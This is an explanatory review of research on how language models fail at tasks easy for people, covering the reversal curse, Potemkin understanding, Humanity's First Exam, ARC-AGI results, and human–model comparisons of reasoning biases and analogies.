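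This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders GPT-4 saw in training, and its training may also have discouraged it from identifying private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry, so that training is not the whole explanation. People might show some of this asymmetry too. A film fan who can name Tom Cruise's mother could easily fail to recognize the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", since a famous name is a much better cue than an obscure one.

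Human memory also has a preferred direction. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and psychologists have repeatedly found that lists are harder to recall in reverse. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in language models. If someone had read 30 sentences about Daphne Barrington and her film and was then asked who directed it, they would at least find her name more familiar than a random one. The models therefore look non-human in their complete lack of transfer rather than in their preference for one direction.

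Changing the training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks instead of only continuing text. On a reversal test with names and descriptions, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks. Both results fit the explanation above, since each method gives the model practice at predicting the earlier part of a sentence from the later part.

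Training on more text is a less dependable fix by itself. Famous facts appear in both orders on the internet, which hides the problem, but Golovneva and colleagues point out that rare facts may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens. A chatbot with web search can also avoid the problem, because the pages it retrieves become part of the prompt. The best test for the reversal curse in a 2026 model would therefore use an obscure fact, with search switched off.

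### Keystone sets and Potemkin understanding

Exams rest on the assumption that a few good questions can show whether someone has understood a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this assumption is justified. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation *f* labels each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*_h is the set of interpretations that people hold, including mistaken ones.

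A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of texts for which the following is true:

if *f* is in *F*_h and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

In other words, no one who misunderstands the concept gets all the keystone questions right. The set can be small because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Suppose people who get haikus wrong believe either that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables or that any three lines with a total of 17 syllables will do. The table shows how each group would label three poems.

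| Interpretation | Poem 1 (5-7-5) | Poem 2 (6-5-6) | Poem 3 (5-7-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not | Haiku |
| "5-8-5" | Not | Not | Not |
| "Any 17 syllables" | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| Erratic | Haiku | Not | Not |

Poems 1 and 2 form a keystone set for people. Anyone who thinks the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 will mislabel the first, and anyone who only checks for a total of 17 syllables will mislabel the second, so a person who labels both correctly must understand the haiku form. The erratic interpretation in the last row also labels both correctly, but it rejects a valid haiku. No person in the example thinks that way, so the exam's designer had no reason to test for it.

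Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has it if it answers every keystone question correctly but still interprets the concept wrongly. Let *F*_l be the set of interpretations a language model might have, and *F*_h the set people might have. An exam designed for people is a valid test of the model if every interpretation in *F*_l is also in *F*_h. It is invalid if models can have a misunderstanding that people don't have and the questions don't detect. The argument has since become part of the debate about general intelligence.

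Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the same concepts, produce new examples and edit incomplete ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word did not rhyme.

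The published classification rates are twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing between two options gives a rate of 1. The table below shows the unscaled percentage of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
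| All seven models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The reported rate of 0.55 for classification therefore means that models got about 72% of the examples right. This is still poor for concepts they could define. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better overall than the others.

The weakest point is the assumption that definitions are keystones. By the paper's own logic, a definition is a keystone only if no person can give it and then misapply the concept, but students often do this. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it, so they ran a second analysis in which a model also had to make several correct classifications to pass the keystone. The model's later answers improved only modestly. This is a good reply to the claim that one definition is too little evidence, but it does not show how people would score.

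"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' errors, and supports this with examples instead of a human baseline. The claim is convincing for rhymes. It is less convincing for psychological biases, where the models had to label posts from a Reddit forum for people who wonder if they are overreacting. An adult who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts' labels for these posts.

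### Models that disagree with themselves

A wrong answer could come from a consistent misunderstanding or from having no stable interpretation. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model for an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked the same model whether the text was an example. Their score is double the share of mismatches, so the average of 0.22 across nine models means that models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases.

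GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for much of that average, with scores of 0.64 and 0.61, while the other seven models averaged 0.11. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04, so by early 2025 some models had almost stopped contradicting themselves on this test. DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied the concepts about as often as the rest, which suggests that its errors were more consistent rather than fewer.

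A further test used no human graders. When a model answered a question from the MMLU exam correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade its own answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those, to catch any model that approves everything. On average, the grades disagreed with the intended correctness of the answers 31% of the time. The reported rate, 0.62, is double that figure.

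Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on Potemkin understanding, because it misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. They also argue that any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading. In one example, Claude was asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it.

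The lower bound is doubtful because an error need not reflect a misunderstanding of the concept. The questions a model writes may be ambiguous or much harder than the exam question it passed, and a person who understands cousins can still lose count of the generations. A model would also fail if it tried to write a wrong answer and accidentally wrote a right one. The two automatic tests are also unlikely to measure a single underlying weakness, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most on the first test but had the lowest and third-lowest rates on the second. The results for human-graded tasks are better evidence.

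### Later work on definitions and their use

Others have since found similar gaps. *CORE* (2025) reports that models can usually recite a mathematical concept correctly but may still misapply it. Its example uses the rational root theorem, which restricts the fractions that can solve an equation with whole-number coefficients. In lowest terms, the numerator must divide the constant and the denominator must divide the leading coefficient. For 2*x*² + *x* − 6 = 0, this allows 3/2, which is a solution, and rules out 2/3. ChatGPT-4o stated the theorem correctly but judged wrongly when the researchers swapped the numerator and denominator in a problem. The researchers propose training models to work from the concept, which treats the gap as something developers can fix.

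The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognize what a character in a story knows with how well they apply what they recognize, for instance to predict what the character will do. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognized mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second set, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did better on one of the more demanding kinds of question than on the simpler ones. The researchers also recovered part of the lost accuracy, so at least some of these errors are failures of performance rather than competence.

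*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested the newest models in this line of work, reasoning versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, alongside models without reasoning. The models judged definitions of technical terms, some of which the researchers had falsified, for example by leaving out an essential phrase. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. The researchers selected these cases because a simpler model had done better, so the cases do not show that reasoning models were worse overall.

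Language models sometimes make an unusual error, marking an incomplete definition as correct after filling in the missing part themselves. One definition described a standby component that takes over, but omitted that it does so when the main component fails. GPT-5.2 supplied that condition in its reasoning and then marked the definition as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of how a computer loads data into memory. Both models knew the concept, and they seem to have missed the omission because of it. Humans may share this error. An engineer who knows the terms well might also miss the omission, much as people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah.

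## Tests made of tasks that most people find easy

Experiments on altered puzzles and unfamiliar number bases can show why a model fails, but each covers only a few tasks. Finding where models fail across many kinds of easy task requires a larger and more varied set of questions. The best models answer most easy questions correctly, so a random selection would produce few errors to study. Test designers therefore look for easy questions that at least one model has already got wrong. The resulting tests help identify where models fail, but they are unreliable for estimating how often models fail on easy questions in general.

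Makers of difficult tests select questions in the same way. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Its organizers rejected any question that a leading model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) says this is why the first results differed so much from those on popular tests, where chatbots scored above 90%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best score by February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while experts score around 90% in their own fields.

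SimpleBench, released in 2024, was an early test of tasks that most people find easy. It has about 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday physical and social situations, many with misleading details. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and the best model at the time, o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, which closed more than four-fifths of the gap. The human baseline is weak because it comes from only nine people, who missed about one question in six. Their average also doesn't show which questions nearly everyone gets right.

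### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, is named after the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts about models' elementary mistakes and expanded them into a pilot set of 500 questions. Many of these questions tested several skills at once, so the researchers defined 23 narrow skills, such as following a rule for manipulating symbols or doing simple sums with money, and wrote new "seed" questions for each.

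A seed question had to pass three yes-or-no checks. The task had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve it without expertise, and a frontier model's failure had to look absurd. 321 seeds met all the requirements. The finished exam has 544 questions across 20 skills, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

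In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave every candidate seed question four times to each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question as a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in general. The same is true of the scores on the impossible everyday requests.

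The filter is mild, though. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would still have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of passing the filter, because it would need only one error in 20 independent attempts. Some seeds probably qualified because one model made a single error. The exam also tested models that were not on the panel and did not exist when the seeds were written.

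Some questions seem to test several skills, although the design requires each question to isolate one. To name the color of the third letter of each word in the neon sign, a model has to separate the words, count letters, recognize colors and keep five answers in order. One wrong color makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that named each color correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would still get the full list wrong in about 5% of attempts.

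### Right once and right every time

The 18 models in the study answered each question six times, without web search or code. The paper distinguishes what a model can do at least once from what it does every time. For a single question, there are three measures:

- pass@1, or single-run accuracy, is the chance that one answer is correct.
- pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four answers is correct.
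- pass⁴ is the chance that all four answers are correct.

The usual way to estimate these from *n* runs, of which *c* were correct, is to consider every possible choice of *k* runs:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The table applies the formulas to six runs and *k* = 4.

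| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

A model that gets a question right half the time thus has a perfect pass@4 and a pass⁴ of zero.

The main score, family pass⁴, gives a model credit for a family of four questions only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each question. Family pass@4 is more lenient, and Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. The Family Reliability Gap is the difference between the two scores.

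The five best models scored 96 to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on family pass⁴, at 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Even that model scored at least 98.5% on the more lenient family pass@4, which therefore hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. As a result, the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, gives almost the same information as family pass⁴ alone.

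Small error rates add up quickly when every answer has to be right. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get four questions in a row right about 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), and all 16 in a family about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, applies this reasoning to automated work and warns that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy could fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, failure would become more likely than success at 23 steps, if errors were independent and nobody caught them.

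However, errors on the exam are far from independent. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-run accuracy was 97.8%, which would give a family score of about 70% if its errors were spread at random. Its actual family score was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families.

A rough count suggests that Astra's errors are concentrated in a small share of the question families. Over six runs of 544 questions, Astra got about 72 of 3,264 answers wrong (2.2%). Its family score is 7.6 points short of perfect, equivalent to about 10.3 of the 136 families. Under the formula above, a single wrong answer removes at least two-thirds of a family's credit. If Kelly and colleagues used that formula, at most 15 families contain any errors, and those families average about five wrong answers in 24.

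So Astra made no errors on roughly nine families in ten and went wrong repeatedly on the rest. This is more like a person who finds a few kinds of picture difficult than one who occasionally slips through inattention. "Reliability" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the exam measures in the best models, since part of the shortfall is a limit on what they can do. Faisal's summary, in which the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", also overstates the errors, because about 8% of families contain a failure but only about 2% of answers are wrong.

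Differences of a few points between models may be due to chance. Questions in the same family resemble one another, so the 544 questions are not independent. Kelly and colleagues therefore resample whole families to calculate the uncertainty. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

### How well people do on the exam

According to Faisal, four raters independently answered each seed question, and the final exam includes only seeds that at least three of them got right. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored 96 to 98%, above the raters' average, but the comparison is loose because the models' figure also covers the variations.

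The average makes it possible to estimate how often the raters disagreed. Each question in the exam has a human score of either 75% or 100%. If a share *x* of the questions has a perfect score, then

0.75 + 0.25*x* = 0.908

and *x* is about 0.63. On this reading, one rater in four was wrong on more than a third of the seeds. Four raters are too few to show that nearly all adults would get a particular question right, and many of the seeds may fall short of that standard. The selection rule also raises the human score, as it did for the raters of the car wash pairs.

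This doesn't mean that the models' errors are like people's. People may lose points by misreading a question or clicking too quickly, and these mistakes should fall on different questions for different people. Astra's errors, however, recur in the same few families. A fair comparison would have one person answer whole families, with breaks, and count how often that person repeats a mistake. The strongest candidates for non-human failures are the seeds that all four raters solved and a leading model repeatedly got wrong.

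### Why pictures are harder

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting distinct objects for 23%. Pictures appear in 316 of the exam's 544 questions, but even after correcting for this, questions with pictures produced errors at least twice as often as questions without. The weaker models probably influence these shares more than the best ones do, since they gave most of the wrong answers.

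Extra reasoning before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. We would expect this if the model loses information before it starts to reason. A program first turns the image into lists of numbers, and the model reasons from those. If the numbers don't capture which path a line takes where it crosses another, the model lacks that information however long it reasons. A person in doubt can look at the picture again and follow the line with a finger. A model that can run code can similarly enlarge part of the image, but the exam did not allow code. Its results therefore apply to models without such tools, and products that have them may do better.

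Earlier tests had found the same weakness with much simpler images. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) asked four models whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed and how many interlocking rings a drawing contained. On average, the models got fewer than 60% of the answers right. When counting rings, they tended to answer five, the number in the Olympic logo, even when the drawing had more or fewer.

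That result suggests that models sometimes answer from memory instead of from the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this by altering pictures of familiar things, such as giving a four-legged animal a fifth leg or adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asking models to count the legs or stripes. The models were perfect on the unaltered subjects but averaged only about 17% accuracy on the altered ones. About three-quarters of their wrong answers were the number that the familiar version would have, whereas wrong answers caused by an inability to count small objects would scatter around the true number. Telling the models to rely on the image or to check their answers raised accuracy by only about two points.

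Models made similar errors on trivial versions of famous puzzles, where they repeated the solution to the original. A person might also miss the animal's extra leg at a glance, but an adult asked to count the legs would normally look at each one. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Humanity's First Exam shows that models still make errors with counting and position in late 2026, but its published error types do not show how many of these errors come from expecting a familiar picture.

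### Three versions of ARC

The longest record of models catching up on an easy test comes from ARC-AGI, a series that François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge beyond ideas such as shape, number and symmetry, and each uses a new rule so that memorized answers don't help.

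GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and language models made little progress over the next four years. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test series, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The organizers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Reasoning models initially scored in the low single digits, in percent.

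ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions to learn how the game responds, guess the goal and then reach it. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Models took about half a year to reach high scores on this version, compared with about five years on the first.

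Roughly 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the ARC-AGI-3 games before launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeats the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people solved each game, not that nearly everyone did. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who gave up or ran out of time. Ordinary people can therefore solve these games, but when a model fails a particular game, some people may have failed it too.

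### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The two scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a game and a model. In the Standard harness, the model has to write notes to carry information forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long.

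The headline scores also come from different settings, because Astra did best with maximum reasoning effort on one harness and with high effort on the other. The table shows its score at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
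| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning effort helped Astra little when its earlier reasoning was preserved. It helped much more when that reasoning was not preserved, perhaps because the model then wrote better notes or had to work things out again. More effort also lowered the total cost on the Standard harness, from almost $50,000 with no reasoning to about $26,000 at the maximum. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. These results suggest that Astra often failed on the Standard harness because it did not carry information forward, rather than because it did not understand the game.

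Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize also expects a future system with general intelligence to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers the previous move and what they were thinking when they made it. Someone who had to rely on written notes after every turn would probably do worse too, although nobody appears to have tested this.

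ARC Prize documents both harnesses in its open-source testing repository and plans to report both results on its leaderboard from now on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is therefore only partly right to describe the Provider Adapter as a proprietary layer that rival developers cannot use. Outsiders cannot inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so they can't tell exactly what Astra remembered.

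Before launch, ARC Prize expected that even if models learned to finish the games, people would still need fewer actions to work out the rules. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up for the games. In a separate trial where it could run code, it also wrote a maze solver and other tools, but ARC Prize does not compare that trial with the human results because the people had no such help.

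### What a nearly perfect score can mean

When models have almost mastered a test, they may have closed a gap with people, developers may have trained them for that kind of test, or the test may have been a poor measure from the start. A second test of the same ability in a different format helps to separate these explanations.

The ARC series has provided this check twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 but still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can master the first test without the general ability to learn new tasks that the series is meant to measure. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploration and memory, so the low score doesn't show that developers had merely trained on grid puzzles. A change of harness moved Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, so the earlier models' scores near zero may also be partly due to how the software handled their memory. That probably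 doesn't explain the whole difference, since Astra did far better than they did on the Standard harness too.

Astra's 99.9% score is good evidence that it can learn the rules of small, closed games at least as efficiently as people. Developers could practice on the public games, but Astra had not seen the hidden ones, so it could not have memorized their solutions. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

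Success on ARC does not carry over to pictures either. Language models normally receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, so they never have to find the edge of a mug or follow a line across a photograph. A later model in the same series, GPT-6.2 Astra, still failed some of the simple visual questions in Humanity's First Exam. Both results can be accurate because the tests require different skills.

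Humanity's First Exam carries almost the opposite risk, that its average score could stay level while models improve. Its designers chose questions that models had failed, and they intend to keep adding more. A public competition open until 15 December 2026 offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. According to Rojas, the prizes are in Kaggle merchandise. If questions that models fail keep replacing those they have solved, the average may not show that the remaining failures have become rarer and harder to find. To measure progress, the organizers would have to keep a fixed set of questions alongside the new ones.

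The exam's private questions can already be used to detect training aimed at the exam. Of its 136 families of questions, 28 are public, containing 112 questions, and the other 108 are private. If a future model does much better on the public families than on private ones that earlier models found equally hard, its developers have probably trained it on the published questions or close copies. If it does equally well on both, and also on new pictures that test the same skills, the improvement is more likely to be real.

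## People and models given the same tasks

Calling a model's error non-human implies that people would not make it, but people sometimes do worse than expected. For example, only 71.5% of the people tested passed the car wash question. Giving people and models the same items can show whether an error is non-human, provided that the conditions do not favor either side.

### What makes a comparison fair

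Psychologists have long had to compare minds that cannot take the same test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who test machines should borrow psychologists' methods. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When they only have to watch a puppet show, they stare longer at objects that float without support, so they evidently expect objects to fall. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar, even though he did not have to speak, which makes it more likely that he lacked the underlying ability.

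Firestone applies this reasoning to image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Changes that people cannot see can make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog. People can make similar mistakes. When researchers designed changes to fool classifiers that received the image through a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly called them dogs. Classifiers also label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

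Sometimes a fair test needs different materials for people and models. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had selected to suit people, but it also dropped sharply on patches selected for classifiers.

One difference remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the drawings were too plain for eyesight to matter, so Firestone accepts this as a real gap between people and those networks.

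For language models, the conditions to match are mostly instructions, practice, time, and whether the solver can write things down or use tools.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Researchers readily doubt a model's good score, because the model may have memorized the answers, but they seldom doubt a bad one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) treats this as a bias and describes two forms of it. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model that passes must still lack the ability if its method differs from the one humans use.

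A test can require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. To test whether a model knows English grammar, researchers can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produces better scores, because a model can follow a grammatical rule without being good at answering questions about grammar.

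A model can also fail because it has too little computation, for example when it must answer without writing out any steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a sentence for more or fewer rounds before it answers. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks and jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favored "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

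Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic had formed a general method but still did badly on new problems until they lost the answers they had memorized. Similar interference could explain why models repeated the old solutions to famous puzzles after researchers had made the puzzles trivial. The models did better in a new setting, which suggests that they had at least some of the ability needed.

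Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a two-route method that no school teaches, which makes it a good case for thinking about mechanistic chauvinism. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, the difference from school methods doesn't matter as long as the model's method works on numbers it has not seen before. A table of memorized sums would fail that standard.

A defender can misuse this approach to excuse any failure, since there is always another obstacle to suggest. The suggestion is useful only if removing the obstacle restores performance without giving away the answer. Jo's follow-up question about how the car would get washed gives away the answer.

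In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that critics examine machines' scores closely but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance used for comparison. The result, which he calls "anthropofabulation", is a habit of measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

### Practice on nested sentences

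In "The keys that the man by the door holds are old", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", even though two singular nouns come between them. Sentences can nest several such clauses inside one another. An earlier study found that people handled agreement in difficult sentences of this kind better than language models.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen each sentence without any introduction. To make up for this, he put a few examples in the models' prompt. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance at first on the hardest sentences.

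The original comparison was therefore between people who had been trained on the task and models that had not, and this difference in preparation explains most of the supposed gap in grammatical ability. The revised comparison isn't exact either, but it still favors the people, because a few examples in a prompt provide less help than a training session.

### Errors that people and models share

Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgment a content effect. For example, suppose that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although the logic is identical. In a classic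 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all the models judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed. Even among arguments of the same type, those that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, and the models were more confident on those that people answered quickly.

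People and models both struggled more with the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver must pick the cards that could prove the rule false, which are D and 7. A D behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as the legal drinking age, and the cards show people's drinks and ages.

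In this study, people did not reliably beat chance on the task overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people and made somewhat different errors. They were less likely to pick the two cards named in the rule and more likely to include a card such as F, which the rule does not cover. This difference could be a small non-human pattern within a weakness that models share with people, but it depended partly on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' probabilities.

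Similar errors do not show that people and models reason in the same way. Models learn from text written by people who make these errors, so they may just be copying the errors. They may also have learned, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true.

Better models resemble people less in this respect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on arguments that agreed or conflicted with intuition. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3% when they agreed and 53.6% when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%, and was less affected by belief than the people in the classic experiments. Some researchers treat human-like bias as a defect to remove. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a contest that penalized this bias by dividing each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where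 CE is the size of the content effect.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If *a b c d* turns into *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* should turn into *i j k m*. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these letter puzzles. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

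Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected, in *Response* (2023), that GPT-3 might do well only on puzzles like those in its training data. GPT-3 did worse when they gave it a scrambled alphabet and, in some puzzles, moved the last letter two places instead of one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also tested people on scrambled alphabets. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave 14 puzzles to each of 263 people. On the simplest type, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The models' accuracy fell with unfamiliar alphabets, most of all with symbols, while people's hardly changed. When a puzzle also required a further step, such as applying the change to a reversed string, people got 36% right and GPT-4 27%. Many of these puzzles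 are so hard for people that a model's wrong answer doesn't count as a non-human failure. The models' drop in accuracy on the simple puzzles is better evidence of such a failure.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to an earlier version of this study, which had 136 human participants according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argue that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. One of their alphabets contains the sequences *k w b f z t* and *q a h v g m*.

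The example *q a h v* → *q a h m* moves the last letter two places along, from *v* past *g* to *m*. To do the same to *k w b f*, the solver has to find *f* and count past *z* to *t*, which gives *k w b t*. Models of the time counted poorly, so Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy then did not differ significantly from people's. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles when letters moved one place and 30 of 60 when they moved two, according to their list of errors. Of its 50 errors, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in the earlier study.

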